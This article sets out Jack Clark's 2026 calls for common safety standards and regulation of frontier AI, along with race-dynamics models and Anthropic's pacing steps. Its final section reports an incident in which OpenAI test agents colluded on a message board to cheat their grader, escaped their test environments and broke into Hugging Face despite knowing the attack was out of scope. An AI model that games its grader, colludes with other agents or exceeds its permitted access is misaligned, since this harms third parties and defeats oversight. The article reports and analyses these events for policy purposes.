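# Jack Clark's 2026 call for common safety standards and robust regulation of frontier AI

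## What did Jack Clark call for, and when?

Jack Clark is a former technology journalist and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Between June and October 2026, in interviews and at conferences, he argued that the companies building the most powerful AI systems need a way to slow down together, and that governments should regulate those companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published longer proposals in the same months, and other Anthropic staff spoke up too, so Clark's requests are easy to confuse with theirs.

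Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them. Which models count changes from year to year, and any law about frontier AI has to account for that. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with less and less human input. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its makers finish the next model sooner. The next model is better at the same work, so with each model people have less to do and less time to check the results. Much of Clark's case for a brake is based on this process.

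### From Bloomberg to Anthropic

Clark comes from Brighton, in southern England, and studied English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, traces his later career in the profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026). He covered data centres and supercomputers for The Register, a British technology site, and moved to Bloomberg in 2014. There he printed out AI papers in bulk and charted the results. The curves for different fields all rose exponentially, and he concluded that AI was a general-purpose technology. In August 2016 he told a colleague that he had left Bloomberg because AI was more important than anything else. He joined OpenAI, then less than a year old, after interviewing Greg Brockman, one of its founders, and asking him on the spot how he could work there.

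He left OpenAI in December 2020 in a group of seven that included Amodei, after what Huxiu describes as a growing dispute with management over how openly to release models. The group then founded Anthropic. Sky News' *Anthropic warns of 'risks of humans losing control over AI'* (2026) dates the company to 2021 and puts its value at $965 billion after a fundraising round in May 2026. Forbes estimated Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion that September.

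News agencies give Clark different job titles. AFP calls him head of public benefit, his current title, while the Associated Press calls him head of policy. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that is one of the better sources for his views.

### June: the brake pedal

On 4 June 2026 Clark told Newsnight, a BBC television programme, that AI developers had an accelerator but no "brake pedal". The remark was widely reported, partly through an AFP report that TechCentral.ie published as *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Anthropic had just published an essay, "When AI Builds Itself", on the prospect of recursive self-improvement. AFP quoted the essay as the company's view, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credited it to Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of Anthropic's research institute, so its argument is his as well as the company's.

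The essay asks for less than the headlines suggest. Fortune's story, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), ran under a line about Anthropic urging a global pause, and the TechCentral.ie title is much the same. Clark and Favaro wrote that the world would do well to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI. They also described a worldwide slowdown as "likely" to be a good thing, so they were hardly neutral about using that option.

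Their conditions were that several large companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stop at the same time, and that each be able to check that the others were following the rules. Otherwise, they warned, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up.

In a longer BBC interview two weeks later, Clark said more about how he might use a brake. The podcast listing, The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), dates the interview to 18 June. He imagined a future in which people collect all the benefits they can in fields such as biology and medical research, and pause AI research while society absorbs the changes. In that scenario, the brake would apply to building new AI systems, and hospitals and laboratories would presumably keep using the ones they have.

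To explain the urgency, Clark told the BBC that Claude already did 80% of Anthropic's coding work and that the share could reach 100% in a couple of years, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Coding is only one part of building a model, and someone still has to decide what to build and judge whether it works. Clark and Favaro also cautioned: "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable".

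He was vaguer about regulation. He told Newsnight that the world would "eventually" have to write "some new regulations" so that people could trust AI systems, according to the BBC's write-up, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline carried. *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (The News International, 2026) reports that he also compared AI with the oil boom of the twentieth century, which he said needed sensible government policy before the public could have confidence in it. "Eventually" suggested little urgency, even though he had likened AI to a car with no brakes. He sounded more impatient by October.

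### July to September: what his colleagues asked for

Several of the requests that people associate with Clark came from his colleagues over the summer. Logan Graham made the call for industry-wide safety standards that Fox Business reported on 23 July (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). Graham leads Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. He warned that models could hack into systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves.

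In the second week of September, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026), he set out a three-step framework to buy time for managing the risks. This is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei also said in the essay that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Fortune, 2026).

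In their June essay, Clark and Favaro warn about the least cautious developers. They are describing what social scientists call a collective action problem, which any joint slowdown has to overcome: all would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone.

### 16 October: toys and racing cars in Bangkok

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank held their annual meetings in Bangkok in mid-October, and AI was a dominant subject. On Friday 16 October, Clark joined a panel on AI and the global economy with Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director; Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada; and Ayesha Khanna, co-founder of the company Addo.

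Georgieva introduced the best-known image from that panel. She compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might fly off the track and kill people, and asked how to put up barriers (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, Associated Press). Clark replied that things were worse than she described: "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars". AFP's story opens with the car as though Clark had introduced the comparison, and places it on the streets instead of a track.

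The phrase "robust regulation" also comes from AFP's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026), whose first sentence has "robust legislation" outside quotation marks. Clark may well have said "robust" on stage, but the word does not appear in any remark that Kurtenbach quotes, or in the quotations in a Portuguese version of the AFP story, Folha de S.Paulo's *Executivo da Anthropic compara IA sem regras a carro de corrida* (2026). The demand itself is plainly Clark's, but he did not specify that day how robust the regulation should be or how to achieve it.

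Clark said the toys he buys for his children are "regulated more than the literal superintelligence" he works on in his day job. The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the panel at greater length than the agencies. In its report, 葛 (2026), *“AI宛如高速夜行、没有刹车的F1赛车”，IMF年会聚焦AI狂飙*, Clark explains that he has been buying plastic toys for his children, aged one and three. The toys come with labels listing what is in them, and they have to pass toxicity tests because small children put things in their mouths. Countries also recognise one another's certificates, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the process in each country.

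Clark based a proposal on that last feature. A developer would test an AI system once, and many countries would accept the result, which would avoid duplicate regulation. In the reports of the panel, this is the closest he comes to asking for common safety standards, meaning shared, checkable requirements that every frontier developer must meet. The proposal is only a sketch, because one country's certificate would be worthless in another unless both governments first agreed on what the test measures and what counts as passing, and the reports don't mention Clark addressing either point.

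He was firmer on who should decide, telling the panel, "It cannot only be companies making these decisions". He said negligence would lead to "some form of chaos". He also thought that the world had begun to take the matter seriously and that work on rules was under way. Georgieva wanted safeguards too, but would leave more of the rule-making to the industry. She backed a blend of self-regulation and input from key governments, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

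Clark then said that President Donald Trump opposed the idea of regulation and that China did not. AFP adds that the Trump administration has called for the industry to police itself. Clark complained that nobody was clear about whether governments were willing to act, and compared the situation to a car roaring around while no one seemed to want to install a guardrail. His description of Washington is a little too simple. TechCentral.ie reported that Trump had signed an executive order in the first week of June giving the government 30 days to conduct a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release. That is far less than a safety law but more than self-policing. AFP does not say which Chinese rules Clark had in mind.

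### 17 October: the Per Jacobsson lecture

The next day Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the same meetings, to an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers. Its focus differed from his remarks about brakes the day before. He published the text two days later in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), where he explained that he had concentrated on how humanity can share in the benefits of AI, given "proper foresight and restraint", and would cover the risks in later issues.

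His main claim was that "the singularity is here". Researchers and science fiction writers have long discussed the singularity, a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. Clark quoted the novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Clark's own version is milder. In the newsletter he writes of the "early stages", and he asked the audience to expect progress in AI, and then in science as a whole, to get faster in the coming years.

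Clark argued that most countries have employed more and more researchers over the past half century and got less out of each of them, and that AI might reverse this. He cited AI systems that have proposed solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem (one of the Millennium Prize problems), the Jacobian conjecture and several problems left by Paul Erdős; viruses that researchers have used AI to design from scratch; drugs designed largely by AI that are already in trials; and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. The world has about ten million researchers today, and Huxiu reports that he spoke of a billion virtual scientists to come. He also said that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. The scientific results are better evidence than this figure, because the volume of code is a poor measure of what the code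 achieves.

In the lecture, Clark warned that AI systems' skill at writing software also makes them good at breaking into it, and that defenders and criminals are now racing to use the same abilities. According to Huxiu's summary, he also called for stricter regulation and, where necessary, slower development. His published text leaves out parts of the speech that he improvised, so the summary and the text may differ. In both versions, he mostly argued that governments should expect more from AI and prepare for it. The quotable lines about regulation come from the panel the day before.

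Clark made his fullest statement on regulation in an interview with Bhatt, editor-in-chief of the IMF's magazine, F&D, on the sidelines of the meetings. "Transparency about safety and security practices should be mandatory", he said in *Bangkok*, her write-up of the interview. He said companies would have to disclose how they keep their technology from being stolen, how they stop a system from breaking out and creating security holes elsewhere, and how they test for safety.

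Clark wanted disclosure to come first, so that people could trace real-world events back to what particular companies did and learn which practices prevent harm. Governments could then write targeted rules. He thought countries could agree on disclosure quickly, because regulators would need no special expertise and several governments had already set up AI security institutes that could work together on tests. He expected a global consensus on transparency to lead to stronger regulation. He seems too hopeful about expertise. Regulators need no special skill to collect a company's account of its own security, but they do need it to find the flaws in that account, which is presumably why he wanted the institutes involved.

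### Clark, Amodei and Anthropic

Clark and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, differ mostly in emphasis. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) counted transparency laws among the measures that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had pursued because nothing stronger seemed possible, and he judged those measures "not enough". Four months later, Clark still put transparency first, though as the start of something stronger. Amodei has also gone further than Clark towards a legislative programme. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for AI legislation and describes what Anthropic is already doing voluntarily to meet them.

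The request for outside scrutiny is the hardest to attribute to Clark. In the AP, AFP and Yicai reports, he does not ask on the panel for independent inspectors inside AI companies; Amodei made that offer. Clark himself has said that companies should not decide alone, that they should have to disclose their safety practices, and that public institutes could help build the tests. In the June essay, he and Favaro also wanted developers to be able to verify that their rivals had slowed down. All of this requires someone outside a company to examine what it does, so it is fair to count scrutiny among his requests, though not the details of Amodei's offer.

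The phrase "warning shots" does not appear in any of those three reports of the panel or in AFP's report of the Newsnight interview, though it would suit Clark's argument. It refers to incidents that do limited harm but show that much worse ones are possible. AFP mentioned the security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused during tests alongside his Bangkok remarks, but did not attribute the connection to him.

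That leaves three requests:

- Frontier developers in different countries should meet common safety standards, so that a test passed in one country counts in the others.
- Companies should have to disclose how they secure and test their models, so that people outside can check the work.
- Governments should use what they learn that way to write binding rules for frontier AI, instead of leaving the decisions to the companies.

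## Why would a company not simply slow down by itself?

Anthropic could slow down at once without anyone's permission. Clark and Marina Favaro accept this in their June essay for Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*, but write that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. Whether they are right depends on how rivals would respond, a kind of problem social scientists were studying long before anyone worried about the speed of AI.

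The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to act in their common interest. Each member bears the full burden of contributing but receives only a small part of the benefit, and it shares in what the others achieve even if it contributes nothing. Olson thought that small groups had a better chance of cooperating, and that large ones needed some way to reward members who contributed or punish those who didn't. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so judging by group size alone, the outlook for cooperation is fairly good.

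Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, spent much of her career studying groups that had avoided the problem. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described Swiss villagers who shared alpine meadows and Spanish farmers who shared irrigation canals, some of them under arrangements that had lasted for centuries. The lasting arrangements tended to have rules their users had helped write, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with each offence. AI developers can't see into each other's data centres the way a farmer can see a neighbour opening a canal gate out of turn.

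### A game with two developers

In this example, two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The first number in each cell below is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs cover everything a developer cares about, including profit and the chance of a disaster. The numbers are only an illustration and don't come from Clark or Anthropic.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
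| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is its dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same ordering of payoffs to set out the case for racing towards human-level AI, then argues against it.

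Trust is no help in this game. Even if A becomes certain that B will slow, A still gains by racing.

Suppose now that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, as a developer might believe if it thought a hurried system was likely to go wrong for everyone, including itself. A now prefers to slow if B slows (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if B races (1 against 0). Two outcomes are therefore stable, both slowing and both racing, and the developers' expectations of each other decide which they get. If A thinks B will slow with probability q, slowing is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so slowing is the better choice when q is above one half.

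Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about which of these two games the companies are in. Good evidence about what the other developer is doing could be enough to get both to slow down in the second game, but in the first, somebody has to make racing less advantageous.

Suppose a regulator catches a racing developer with probability p and fines it F, so the expected penalty for racing is pF. In the first game, racing against a rival that slows is then worth 4 − pF, compared with 3 for slowing. Racing against a rival that also races is worth 1 − pF, compared with 0 for slowing. Slowing is therefore dominant once pF exceeds 1. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine must exceed 4, the full payoff from racing alone, but if it catches half, the fine need only exceed 2. Smaller penalties still help in the second game, because A can slow with less confidence that B will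 too. With an expected penalty of 0.5, A should slow if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that B will.

Each of Clark's three requests affects this calculation. A common standard defines what counts as a breach, outside scrutiny raises the chance of detection, p, and regulation sets the fine, F. Since p and F are multiplied, neither inspections nor fines deter a company without the other. A developer outside the regulator's reach faces no fine, which is one reason China comes up so often in this debate.

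Customers might do some of the punishing. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which unsafe developers may be found out and then earn nothing, because people refuse to adopt their products. If the chance of being found out is p, racing alone in the first game is worth 4(1 − p), which is less than the 3 from mutual slowing once p is above a quarter. The threat of a ruined reputation can therefore make mutual slowing stable. But if B races, A still gets something by racing and nothing by slowing, so A is better off racing too.

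### What the race models find

The best-known formal model of an AI race is "Racing to the precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its set-up. Each firm has a capability, which is the speed at which it could build transformative AI without precautions, and it gives up some of that speed for safety. The firm with the most speed left wins, and a disaster may follow if it built its system unsafely. Each firm can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same.

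Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about one another's capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind can take hardly any safety precautions if it wants to stay ahead. This suggests that transparency about capabilities may not make the race safer.

The result depends on each firm choosing only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and watch each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

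The outcome then depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the second game above.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, setting α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, and the hazard at 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then resumes racing, gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit. If it races from the start, it gets 0.3448. Slowing first therefore lowers its payoff by about 1.5%, which is small but enough to keep a profit-maximising firm racing. The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, so a firm that also cared about harm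 to others would have more reason to slow down.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency helps. If a firm can hide its progress for time L, it can gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, which makes cheating attractive when L is long. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, firms use what they know about a rival to decide how much safety to cut, and the race ends before anyone can respond. Real developers train one AI system after another, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

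How much would one company achieve by slowing alone? Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put a number on it. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan follows them from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field:

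| | Capability research at the other labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% of computing power | 75% |
| One lab slows almost to a stop | 35% | 57% |
| One rule slows all three by as much | 0.06% | 6% |

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule achieves. This still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, and rivals slow down a little instead of speeding up to take advantage. Their response depends partly on the size of the prize Gan chose. With a smaller prize, rivals may speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

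Gan also shows why the labs race. If they acted together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for earning their money later. A lab acting alone would require a cut of 8.3 points. It counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, which raises the threshold to 0.75 points, and the fear of losing the prize adds the other 7.5.

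The reliability of these figures depends on their inputs. Gan took the 75% and the 18-month racing period from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the incentive to win so that labs would race at the speed he had assumed. The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly halts capability research and extends the 18 months to 69. A rule that delays arrival by no more than a year leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

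In one of his results, every lab has to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, and the racing labs respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing power that had served their customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% with a common rule on speed as well. This should worry Clark, because a common safety standard that leaves speed alone would lose part of its benefit to faster racing. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September.

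*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They reacted to the opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in an experiment have much less at stake than a company does, but the result suggests that the company most likely to cut corners on safety is the one in second or third place, and a pause by the leader would not directly restrain it.

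### Favaro and Clark's argument

Most of the June essay is evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Favaro and Clark cite METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete on their own. In March 2024 Claude could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later it could handle tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and a year after that, 12 hours. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

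The evidence on judgement is weaker, and so far people are better at deciding which experiments are worth running. Favaro and Clark took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

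Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, which is where they think things are heading, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction. In the third, AI reaches full recursive self-improvement. The supply of computing power would then set the pace, and small faults in one model might grow in its successors until people lost control. They don't claim to know how this third future would turn out.

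They argue against pausing alone because, if AI speeds up the work of building better AI, a company that keeps going while others stop could pull away from them. They write that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the inspections and the trust behind such agreements took decades to build. A credible pause would also need agreed terms for when it starts, when it ends and who decides.

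Favaro and Clark also expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if developers could verify what others were doing and others at or near the frontier did the same. This puts Anthropic in the second game, since it is saying that it would rather slow down with its rivals than race alone. But when Favaro and Clark warn about quiet defection, they assume that at least some of those rivals are in the first game. They don't say which, and a rival could easily say the same about Anthropic.

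The warning about the least cautious developers is strongest when the leading company is also the most careful. Favaro and Clark's essay gives plenty of evidence that Anthropic is fast, but none that it is safer than the companies behind it. If Anthropic isn't safer, another company overtaking it would be bad for Anthropic but not obviously bad for anyone else.

### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could use the time to study current models, which can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks. He believes even another year or two before models reach critical capabilities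 could greatly reduce the risk.

He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become better at helping to build their successors. Some outside evidence supports him. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of that acceleration to AI.

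Amodei's second reason is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but he worries that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at the dates in this forecast.

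Anthropic can take the first of the three steps in his plan, letting in outside evaluators, by itself. The second step, common safety standards and limits on speed, needs the whole industry in democratic countries to take part, and the third needs other governments, including authoritarian ones. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do the safety work without giving up their commercial position. A common rule has the same advantage in Gan's model, because no lab loses its place when all of them slow by the same amount.

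### What Anthropic did on its own

On 30 November Anthropic slowed down on its own. In the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

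Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said Anthropic paused to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

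The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay itself (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run but not the research around it. The group uses a computer model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. It runs the model with and without a measure, compares the dates on which AI reaches various milestones, and takes the median because the results vary widely. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

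The 14-day wait does more, if Anthropic keeps it up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their own estimates on the AI Futures Project's latest model. They also tested a longer wait because Amodei has proposed a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
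| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits gain so little time because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wanted.

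All of these estimates come from one model, whose makers expect events to move very quickly. In November they forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The estimates also measure time, which isn't quite what Anthropic wanted, since six weeks of security work could make the weights harder to steal even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

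The modelling also suggests that Anthropic may not have given up much research progress. If its research continues well enough during the delay that capabilities slip by only a few days, its rivals gain only a few days on it. The larger sacrifice is probably commercial, since Anthropic can't earn money from a model it hasn't trained or won't release. So the November steps show that a company can slow down alone and survive, at least for a few weeks, but they are too mild to show what a serious slowdown by one company would achieve or how much the company would lose.

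### Can the leader go first?

Some people think a leader should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits are smaller than they look, so holding back can be in a developer's own interest. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a profit-seeking leader slows down alone if the danger is great enough.

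That last result is uncomfortable for Anthropic, because it means the excuse that rivals won't stop gets weaker as the danger grows. Amodei answers that he doesn't think the danger is that bad. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

How long a company can slow down also depends on the size of its lead. A company that is three months ahead can spend three months on safety and still be level with its closest rival. It can't spend the year or two that Amodei wants without falling well behind, and by his own account few American companies have a lead of more than a few months.

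Amodei has a different theory of what one company can do, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a good practice, and market pressure makes other companies copy it. When recruits join because of such a practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

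In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a poor trade-off. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety "woefully inadequate". He also points out, and Amodei concedes, that a company can set a good example from second place.

Competition for recruits could plausibly spread popular safety practices, because a company that copies one gains recruits and loses little. A slowdown is harder to spread this way, because a company that doesn't slow down gains ground on one that does. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge on speed fails for this reason.

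Like Anthropic, OpenAI has talked about restraint. In August, before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of the company's work. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5.

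On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the exchange and noted that companies rarely share such data. But he warned that a limit based on loss would not cover the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could keep to the limit and go on racing in that stage.

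## Which incidents served as warning shots?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The largest attack was by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. That attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down.

A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm but whose cause could do far more damage in slightly different conditions, such as with a more capable model or a more important target. People also have to notice the incident in time to act on it.

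A warning shot is good evidence that something can happen. One escape from a test environment shows that agents can escape. It is weaker evidence of how often they will, because estimating that also requires knowing how many other tests passed without trouble. It is weaker still as evidence of how bad the next escape will be, because the next agents may have different goals and may face stronger or weaker defences.

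How much an incident should change someone's mind depends on what else could have caused it. As a made-up example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that today's training methods produce agents that will do great harm once they are capable enough. If the incident is three times as likely when that is true as when it is false, their estimate should rise to about 43%, which is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8). If careless security would have led to the same incident either way, their estimate should stay at 20%. Much of the disagreement about the summer's incidents is about how much more likely they were if the training methods are dangerous than if they are not.

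### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI began a round of tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release contributed most to the incident, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents’ actions and reasoning.

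OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. It had also accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they noticed one another, and on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

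The agents were trying to fool the program that graded their work. They wrongly believed it would check whether they had found each answer in the intended way, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. It appointed recruiters, who approached agents with little time left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the group something.

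On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and began moving through its systems. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during this phase, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. The agents' reasoning shows they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical. They took part because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

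The attack weakened on 12 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended by then, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and the break-in had taught the agents little about the marking program. Neither is a safeguard, since the agents would have had reason to carry on if their runs had been longer or they had found something more useful.

Amodei thought the attack did little damage. Hugging Face may have disagreed. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026), an article on the trade site Auton AI News, reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems. It recovered, so the harm was still limited enough for the attack to count as a warning shot.

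### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI admitted in the report that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The agents had also got into other companies' systems. Cross dates their first probing of Hugging Face to 13 May, two months before the main attack.

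OpenAI had overlooked earlier warnings before the July attack, which was the first it couldn't overlook. The independent investigators can't say much about why it overlooked the others, because they looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own handling of the affair. For an explanation, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account.

Further allegations followed in September that OpenAI's agents had scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*). Scanning a system means checking it for openings, which is well short of breaking in. Still, given the number of scans, it seems that nobody was watching the agents closely.

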